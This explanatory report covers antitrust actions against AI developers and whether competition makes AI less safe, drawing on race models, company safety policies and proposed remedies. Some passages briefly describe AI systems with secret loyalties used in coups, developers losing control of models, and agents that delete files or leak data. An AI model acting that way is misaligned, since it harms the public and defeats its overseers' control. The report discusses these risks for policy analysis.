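In June 2024, according to press reports, the two federal antitrust agencies divided responsibility for investigating the AI industry. The Justice Department took Nvidia, and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. Late that year the FTC opened a broader investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors. Neither agency routinely announces such investigations, so their progress is hard to judge. Law360 named Amazon and Apple in its list of the big monopolization trials still ahead.

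The FTC had more success with a merger. In December 2021 it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. In September 2025, while China and the United States were negotiating over trade, China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier acquisition.

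The people in charge of American enforcement have changed. In March 2025, soon after Ferguson took over the FTC, President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, although the FTC Act lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and her case led to the Supreme Court decision that weakened the agency's independence. At the Justice Department, Slater left in February 2026 after less than a year.

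In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. A president who can remove commissioners at will can enforce such an instruction, but he could also push the agency to investigate a company he dislikes. The FTC's loss of independence therefore does not necessarily reduce enforcement, but it does make enforcement harder to predict from the law alone.

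The FTC's most visible recent action against AI developers relies on consumer protection law, not antitrust law. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

### Merger reviews in the United Kingdom

The CMA looked at more of these deals than any other authority, and it did not block or change any of them. British law allows it to investigate a "relevant merger situation", which requires one company to gain some control over another. The three levels of control, from lowest to highest, are material influence, de facto control, and legal control, which usually means a majority of the votes. The target must also have large enough sales in the United Kingdom, or the two companies must have a large enough combined share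 of supply.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Outside merger law | Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Cleared | Hiring the team counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger law | Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million, and the combined share of supply was below 25 percent |
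| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger law | Google had no material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger law | Microsoft's influence had not risen to de facto control |

The Inflection decision is probably the most useful precedent for critics of concentration. Microsoft never bought Inflection, but it hired the company's staff and licensed its technology, and the CMA treated the two together as a merger. The CMA can therefore review some acqui-hires as mergers.

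The OpenAI review took much longer. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft had helped to bring him back. The CMA did not formally open an inquiry until March 4, 2025, and it closed the inquiry the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2025). Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, as Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains, so the CMA considered whether that influence had since become de facto control. It decided that it had not, taking into account changes the companies had made to their partnership during the review.

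Some critics suspected that the decision was political. The government was pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, and TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported the view that this had influenced the result. Six weeks before the decision, ministers had replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. That is suggestive, but the legal grounds can explain the decision without politics, since Microsoft did not control OpenAI's board and OpenAI was by then buying computing power elsewhere.

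A more serious problem is that a company can buy influence over a start-up before anyone has reason to notice. Microsoft's 2019 stake in OpenAI attracted little attention because OpenAI was small. The same level of influence became far more valuable as OpenAI grew, but a start-up's growth does not count as a new merger. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also faced this problem. It concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft had gained a competitively significant influence in 2019, but that German merger law did not apply because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany then.

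The CMA has since turned to newer powers that do not depend on a merger. Under a 2024 act, it can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry group recommended that the agency consider this status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google the status in search. The decision covers the AI summaries that appear with search results but not the Gemini assistant. Three months later, the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their work out of those summaries.

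### WhatsApp and the other European cases

The European Commission also looked first at Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so European merger law did not apply. It then asked the companies about the exclusive parts of their agreement under the ordinary antitrust rules. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that the Commission could not take referrals from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. In December 2024 the Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing AI chips, without conditions.

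Its strongest action on AI concerns WhatsApp, which Meta owns. AI companies had offered chatbots inside the app through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. On October 15, 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. Existing providers had until January 15, 2026 to leave, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, and only Meta's own assistant would remain.

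Italy's competition authority acted first and ordered Meta to suspend the policy there in December 2025. The Commission opened its own investigation under Article 102 the same month. In March 2026 Meta gave its rivals access again for a fee, but on June 9 the Commission ordered it to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before the ban.

The order against Meta was an interim measure, a temporary order made before the Commission has decided whether the company broke the law. To impose one, the Commission must show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) found that Meta appeared to dominate consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area, and that the fee had the same practical effect as the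 old ban. The Commission had rarely used this power, and The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) called the order the first of its kind since 2019. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about OpenAI, which has little need for a subsidy, but the Commission was thinking mostly of smaller developers, which need a way to reach customers much more than OpenAI does. The Commission also rejected Meta's other arguments, including a claim that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published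 by EU Commission*.

The order came less than eight months after the ban, whereas Mehta's data-sharing rules had taken more than five years and were still not in use. By moving faster, the Commission accepted a greater risk of being wrong. The order can last until June 2029, so Meta might serve its rivals for three years before learning that it had never broken the law. However, the Commission can lift the order at any time, and a start-up that fails for lack of customers is unlikely to come back.

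In December 2025 the Commission opened another case, on whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms. The Commission is concerned that publishers cannot refuse this use without losing their place in Google's search results, and that Google bars competing developers from training on YouTube videos that Google itself can use.

Earlier, in March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about paying for news. Among other things, Google had trained its Bard chatbot, the forerunner of Gemini, on publishers' work without telling them. The authority also raided the offices of the chipmaker Nvidia in September 2023 and published a study of competition in generative AI in June 2024. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing charges against Nvidia.

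The European Union also has the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which sets duties in advance for very large platforms, called gatekeepers. The Commission does not have to prove an abuse under the act, but it has to find a duty that covers the conduct. Although Meta is a gatekeeper, the Commission could not easily use the act in the WhatsApp case. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that the relevant duty opens messaging services to other messaging services and does not cover chatbots.

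The act fits Google better. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services the same access to Android phones that Gemini has, and to settle whether chatbot providers can obtain its search data. Two months earlier it had begun examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers, although they do not meet the act's usual thresholds for number of users. If the Commission decides that they should, Amazon and Microsoft could face something like the duties of equal treatment that AI Now proposes, without anyone having to prove that they had mistreated an AI developer.

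### The orders and the place of safety

Authorities and courts have issued at least four binding decisions against companies that make large AI models: Mehta's judgment, the two WhatsApp orders and the French fine. Google and Meta were the only targets, although OpenAI and Anthropic have also answered many questions from authorities. In each case, the company's power came from an older business, such as search or messaging, and the authority wanted to stop it from using that power unfairly in AI. None of the four decisions rests on a finding that a company dominates AI models.

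Safety played no real part in any of the four, and it did not decide the merger reviews either. Mehta came closest to considering it, by requiring a company that wants Google's data to protect it, submit to audits and pose no risk to American national security, but the company does not have to show that its models are safe. This is roughly what one would expect, since the test under the statutes is whether conduct harms competition, and an authority that refused a company access because its chatbot was dangerous would be on weak legal ground. So far, the dangers of AI have come up in antitrust litigation mainly in a private suit over the developers' calls for a slowdown.

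## Does competition between AI developers make AI less safe?

Critics of market concentration want more companies to compete in AI. Many people who worry about catastrophic accidents think competition adds to the risk, because a developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose its lead to one that doesn't. If they are right, weakening the largest developers could make AI more dangerous. The theoretical argument that competition reduces safety is fairly strong, at least for harms that fall mostly on people other than the customer. But there is little direct evidence from AI companies, and competition probably improves some kinds of safety.

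### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The variable *e* measures the hostility between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

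Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.0, each knows the other's capability, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.9. The second team could beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.1. It would then have a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster, but it would take the gamble because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.5, which raises its score to 1.0. The second team can match that only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

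The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the hostility from 1 to 0.5 would let a team with a lead of 0.5 take every precaution. The second team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than the 0.5 it gets if the leader succeeds.

Adding teams shrinks the best team's expected lead over the second-best. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, that expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1). At maximum hostility between teams, the leader's expected safety equals its expected lead, so the risk of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1), which rises from 2/3 with two teams to 5/6 with five.

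These figures are for the case where every team knows every other team's capability. If nobody knows anything, even about their own team, the risk is lower, at 1/2 with two teams and 4/5 with five, because no leader discovers that a rival is close behind and cuts precautions in response. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 4, the formulas give a risk of 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

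### What later models change

The risks in the first example are so high because the model makes harsh assumptions. It assumes that the winner takes the whole prize and that safety precautions always slow a team down. It also assumes that no court holds careless developers liable for harm and that no customer prefers a safer product. Each team chooses its precautions only once, so it can't respond to what a rival does.

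Some of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to do it.

In two later models, a developer that ignores precautions can hurt itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), such a developer moves faster but risks a setback, and the risk grows the more often it ignores precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and customers abandon a careless developer if they find out. If ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, its market share rises from 50 to 60 percent. But a one-in-six chance that customers find out and leave brings its expected share back to 50 percent. A modest chance of exposure can therefore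 cancel the advantage of speed if customers care about the danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to describing today's industry, although its figures are illustrative and not forecasts. In the starting scenario, partly borrowed from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, three companies each put half of their computing power into research on stronger models. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If a single rule held all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

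There are two reasons for the gap. Each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Each also hopes to win the market by arriving early, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when one company wins instead of another. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the risk added up over time, by at least

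*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 7.5 percent and *π* at one half, which gives 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, the companies would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.25 percent, the value of *r*.

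The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent with two companies in the race and rises to 81 percent with four or five.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. With a starting risk of 25 percent, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan's model also assumes that researchers use the delay to learn how to make the next system safer. If they learned nothing, moving more slowly would only expose everyone to the danger for longer.

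Requiring each company to spend more on safety would help less than one might expect, because the companies would also do more research. If safety's share of computing power rose from 5 to 25 percent, the racing companies would raise research's share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent.

Rivals can also restrain each other without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading company gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both companies raced and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace is then better for both if the risk of disaster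 from racing exceeds 10 percent a year.

Whether two competing AI companies race depends on how high the risk is. When it is low, both race. When it is high enough, a company would rather slow down even if its rival did not, so racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and the companies may race only because each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the 2013 model, in which knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In their model, companies can respond to each other, so a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. AI developers make new decisions all the time, so the newer model is probably the better guide. But developers also keep their most capable AI systems private for a while, and restraint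 is hardest when progress is hidden.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in a 2019 paper that Felstead quotes. All developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes how this happens. One company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner and improves its market position, so the others cut theirs to catch up. They all end up in roughly the same market positions as before, but spend less on safety than they would like.

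The race model gives a rough idea of how much expected payoff teams lose when they take fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) averages over capabilities, so each team is equally likely to win. With two fully hostile teams and an expected safety level of 1/3, each team's expected payoff is 1/6. It would be 1/2 if both teams took every precaution.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between safety and being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, each one keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do more harm than good, because dropping out would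 not protect it from a catastrophe caused by another company, and staying in gives it a chance to win. Giving each company more resources makes AGI safer when the number of companies is below that threshold, but more dangerous when it is above.

Economists disagree about how much one company can achieve by slowing down on its own. According to University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that convincingly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan's figures suggest a weak response. If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize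 were smaller, the rivals might even speed up when one company slowed down slightly.

### What AI developers have done

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. No developer has yet acted on such a promise.

OpenAI's more recent policy is closer to what the models predict. In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision. The full *Preparedness Framework* allows an adjustment only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the other developer has done, publicly admits that it is making a change, judges that the change does not meaningfully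 increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The last condition is a real limit because, if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful one could never relax its safeguards. Standards would fall only if a company without such a rule lowered its own first. The condition about overall risk is weaker because it is easier to meet when rivals behave badly. If a competitor's model already gives an attacker most of the help they need, weaker safeguards at OpenAI add little to the overall risk.

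Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The July version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

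Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is very close to how the leader behaves in the 2013 model, where it can be only as safe as its lead allows. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. It also says it might pause in other circumstances.

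These policies show that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, consider their rivals' behavior when they decide how careful to be, but not how much less careful competition has made them. A company has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision that also earns it more money, and nobody can observe what either company would have done without rivals.

Employees have less reason to make excuses for their companies. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. It had more than 1,300 signatures by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signers may have appealed to the government because they doubted that their employers could slow down alone, although some may have had other reasons.

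### Experiments and other industries

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. How safely people played did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although the researchers had expected safer play when the maximum was higher. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

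In the fullest version of the analysis, players whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had about 1.8 times the odds of making one themselves. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a player's position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers turned to these analyses after their original predictions had failed. Each player also faced exactly one opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether having more competitors makes people more reckless.

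Vehicle inspections provide better evidence on that point. Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people bear most of the harm from the pollution when a car passes that should have failed. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Places with many garages may differ in other ways that affect the results, but the risk of losing customers is a plausible explanation for the leniency.

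AI safety measures sometimes protect other people while only inconveniencing the customer. For example, a chemist whose harmless question sets off a filter against weapons research may switch to a less careful model.

The research on banks is more divided. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that growing competition had made American banks riskier, because a bank with a protected market has future profits to lose if it fails. He found that banks with more market power held more capital. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that such banks also charge more for loans, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) compared 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the market, but that rules restricting competition were associated with more fragile banking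 systems.

The number of companies may therefore be a poor measure of competitive pressure. Three developers could race harder than six if the winner expected to take the whole market. Gan's figures fit this, since halving the value of a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one of the three companies produces.

### The race to the top

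Dario Amodei, a prominent defender of competition on safety, runs Anthropic, one of the competing developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its practices because they want the same employees and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

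This is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to an AI company and many of them care about safety. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, and the argument suits Anthropic well. The best public example is probably Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and GovAI says such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, the promise to pause, which was the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, did not last even at Anthropic.

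Outside evaluation may be a second example. Anthropic committed on its own to give evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator at each company. Government pressure may explain their signing just as well as competition does, and the accord has no penalties.

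Amodei does not deny that there is also a race to the bottom. He also admits to a tension in his own strategy, because a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's rivals adopt its safety methods but also work faster to catch up, overall risk could rise or fall.

Competition should help most with the kinds of safety that customers can see and benefit from. A business does not want an AI agent that deletes its files or leaks its data, and it can switch to a more reliable one. The business benefits much less from precautions against a stranger building a weapon or a developer losing control of a model. The race models are about these dangers, and customers may not learn that a developer has been careless about them until it is too late to switch.

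A monopolist would have nobody to race and would stand to lose the whole industry's profits in a disaster. But if it became careless, its customers and employees could not easily leave, and they would have no competing model to compare with its own. It would also have little financial reason to care about harm to others. Suppose a monopolist is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it in a disaster. If delaying a release would cost it $20 billion and reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, the delay would save it only $10 billion on average, so it would release the model. If the disaster would also cost everybody else $10 trillion, the delay would save the world as a whole $110 billion on average. Gan's common rule has the same weakness because it maximizes the companies' own payoff. Even a company with no rivals would move too fast unless liability or regulation made it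 take other people's losses into account.

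## Which antitrust remedies would make AI safer, and which would make it riskier?

Among antitrust remedies, limits on contracts and investments probably carry the least safety risk and compelled publication of models the most, while a break-up could make AI safer or riskier. If a court makes a developer publish its most capable model, anyone can copy it and nobody can take it back. By contrast, enforcers who block a merger between two leading developers can allow a merger later if the decision turns out badly.

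### Four channels from market structure to safety

Market structure affects safety by changing how many developers are racing, how much money and staff each can devote to safety, how easily governments can monitor them, and how widely dangerous capabilities spread.

Most of the race models predict that more rivals mean less caution. Competition also reduces the profits that could pay for safety research. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model in which market power equals 1 divided by the number of equal firms. Market power falls from 1 to 0.2 as a market goes from one firm to five, but only from 0.1 to 0.04 as it goes from ten to twenty-five. The first few competitors therefore reduce profits the most, and AI already has that many. Larger companies can still fund more safety research, though. According to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook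 for billions in compute* (2026), Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. One percent of that is $97 million, which few start-ups could match. But a rich company can also spend its profits on developing AI faster.

Governments can watch a few companies more closely than they can watch many. A regulator with 60 inspectors could put 20 in each of three developers, or two in each of thirty. If there were only one developer, however, the regulator would have no other company to compare it with, and no rival engineers could notice that something was wrong. Inspectors also need legal authority. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that monitors who work inside AI companies without government force behind them will either take jobs there or be outmatched, because the companies pay so much more.

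Each additional developer with a dangerous model is also another target for thieves. If every developer had a 5 percent chance of losing its model to a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten.

### The dangers of concentration

Concentration also has dangers, which weigh against the case above for having few developers. The most serious is that a few people could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI could do much of their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists three risk factors: an AI workforce that is loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

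Competition reduces the risk of exclusive access, because rivals have similar systems, and it gives more experts a chance to discover secret loyalties. It does little to prevent power from concentrating inside a company. If one developer is well ahead and its chief executive alone controls its best model, five weaker rivals may offer little protection. This argument is theoretical, since nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup.

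Another danger is that products built on the same model share its flaws, a problem researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose ten hospitals each rely on an AI system that fails one day in 100. If the systems fail independently, all ten will almost never fail on the same day, but if they run on one model, they all fail together one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but patients can't turn to another hospital when the shared model fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of this risk in finance and healthcare.

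More developers reduce the risk only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Being from the same company raised this rate by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, as the rate was 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average ones. In a second set of 349 models, the same-company effect was larger, at 6.6 points, but still small next to the excess of about 30 points over random guessing. Breaking up a developer would therefore probably do little to diversify AI's mistakes.

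The same researchers found that a model grading other models tends to accept wrong answers it would also have given. This is a problem for any company that uses one AI system to check another, even if the checker comes from a competitor.

These figures may overstate how alike the models are, because two models can both fall for a tempting wrong answer without having much else in common. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for some questions being harder for every model, the excess agreement shrank sharply or even reversed. But this adjustment can also hide real similarity. For OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design, it attributed the shared mistakes to hard questions and left almost no excess agreement. The excess agreement reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They could not tell whether hard questions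 or real similarity explained the agreement across the full set of models.

Large companies can also use their wealth to weaken safety laws, and a few rich companies can agree on a lobbying position more easily than fifty small ones. On the other hand, companies with thin profits may resist costly safety rules more strongly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) argue that an AI oligopoly harms politics and national security, and they prefer regulation in advance to antitrust suits afterward.

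Finally, a company can become too important to shut down. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The British government then began assessing how much damage losing access to such models would do, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Similarly, a regulator that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model may hesitate to order it offline if hospitals and banks can't switch to another supplier within a day.

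### The remedies compared

The table shows the likely effect of each remedy compared with not imposing it. An asterisk marks an entry that rests partly on measurements or company documents. The others rest only on reasoning, including the race models.

| Remedy | Racing | Safety budgets | Government oversight | Spread of dangerous capabilities | Dangers of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
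| Separate cloud companies from developers | Unclear | Smaller, mainly for new developers* | Slightly easier | Little change | Lower |
| Block mergers between developers | More | Smaller | Harder | Slightly more | Lower |
| Block purchases of start-ups | Slightly more | Unclear | Little change | Little change | Slightly lower |
| Require equal access to chips and cloud | More | Unclear | Depends on the conditions | More | Lower |
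| Require sharing of search data | Slightly more | Little change | Little change | Little change | Slightly lower |
| Require release of model weights | Unclear | Smaller | Much harder | Much more | Less power for the leader, more shared flaws* |
| Limit exclusive deals and shared directors | Little change | Slightly smaller* | Little change | Little change | Slightly lower |

### Separating cloud companies from developers

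Structural separation would force Google to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. The number of leading developers would stay the same, but a new owner of Gemini might behave differently. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits and wait years for a return. An independent Gemini company would have to raise money or sell products quickly, which would give it more reason to race but less money to do so. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

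AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* offers a safety argument for separation. If different companies supply the chips, computing power and models, one cautious company at any level can slow down the others, whereas safety in a fully integrated industry depends on a single company being careful.

This is true in principle, but a cloud company rarely has a reason to turn away a big customer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing power. The better argument for separation is that it helps with oversight. When a developer rents its computers from an independent company, that company has its own records of how much computing power the developer used, and the government can compare them with the developer's records.

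### Mergers and purchases of start-ups

A merger between two leading AI developers would leave one fewer company in the race. It could also widen the merged company's lead, giving it more time for safety work. But the company might use its former rival's data centers to develop AI faster. If a leader bought a struggling developer with a lot of computing power but few good researchers, the race could speed up even with one fewer competitor.

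With only three leading developers, the case for blocking a merger between any two of them is strong. A merger would improve safety only if the merged company chose caution, but it would certainly eliminate an independent rival, which is hard to reverse. The case for blocking an acquisition is weaker when the developer being bought is small and about to fail. If no one buys the company, its staff may scatter and its models may go to whoever pays the most for them.

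Purchases of start-ups matter less for racing, because most start-ups are far from the frontier. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, urges enforcers to look more closely at "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young competitor before it becomes a threat. Matt Perault argues in the same publication that Big Tech's investments in AI start-ups probably help competition and that burdensome regulation threatens it more.

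When an AI developer buys a start-up, what the start-up sells matters more for safety than its size. If five developers all use the same small company to test their models' security and one of them buys it, the other four may lose a good tester. Enforcers should be more suspicious of that purchase than of the purchase of a start-up that makes another writing assistant. But banning developers from buying any start-ups would go too far, because many investors fund start-ups hoping to sell them to a larger company.

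### Access to chips, data and weights

A duty to offer chips and cloud computing to everyone on equal terms would help smaller developers catch up, which would make power less concentrated and add competitors to the race. It could also take away a cautious supplier's power to refuse service, which AI Impacts describes, because the supplier would have to serve reckless customers too.

An equal-access rule for computing power can avoid forcing suppliers to serve unsafe developers if it lets them refuse customers that fail a published safety standard. A supplier must then hold its own models to the same standard, or it will have an easy excuse to shut out rivals. Equal access on these terms might improve oversight, because developers would have to meet the standard to get computing power.

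The risk of compelled sharing depends on what is shared. Search data of the kind Google must share helps a chatbot answer questions about the news but is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Access to a finished model through the developer's servers is riskier, although the developer can still watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once a company releases the model's weights, users can run it on their own computers and train away its safeguards.

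Defenders of open weights worry about concentration. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". He was responding to an August 2026 post in which Amodei argued that open models solve only part of the problem, because people still need computing power to train and run them. Amodei has a commercial interest in that argument, but he is right about the computing power.

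Forcing the leading developer to release its model weights could also make shared flaws more common. If a hundred companies build on those weights, there are more sellers but still only one underlying model. On the larger of the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues studied, models with the same base architecture agreed on their errors 7.6 points more often than other pairs.

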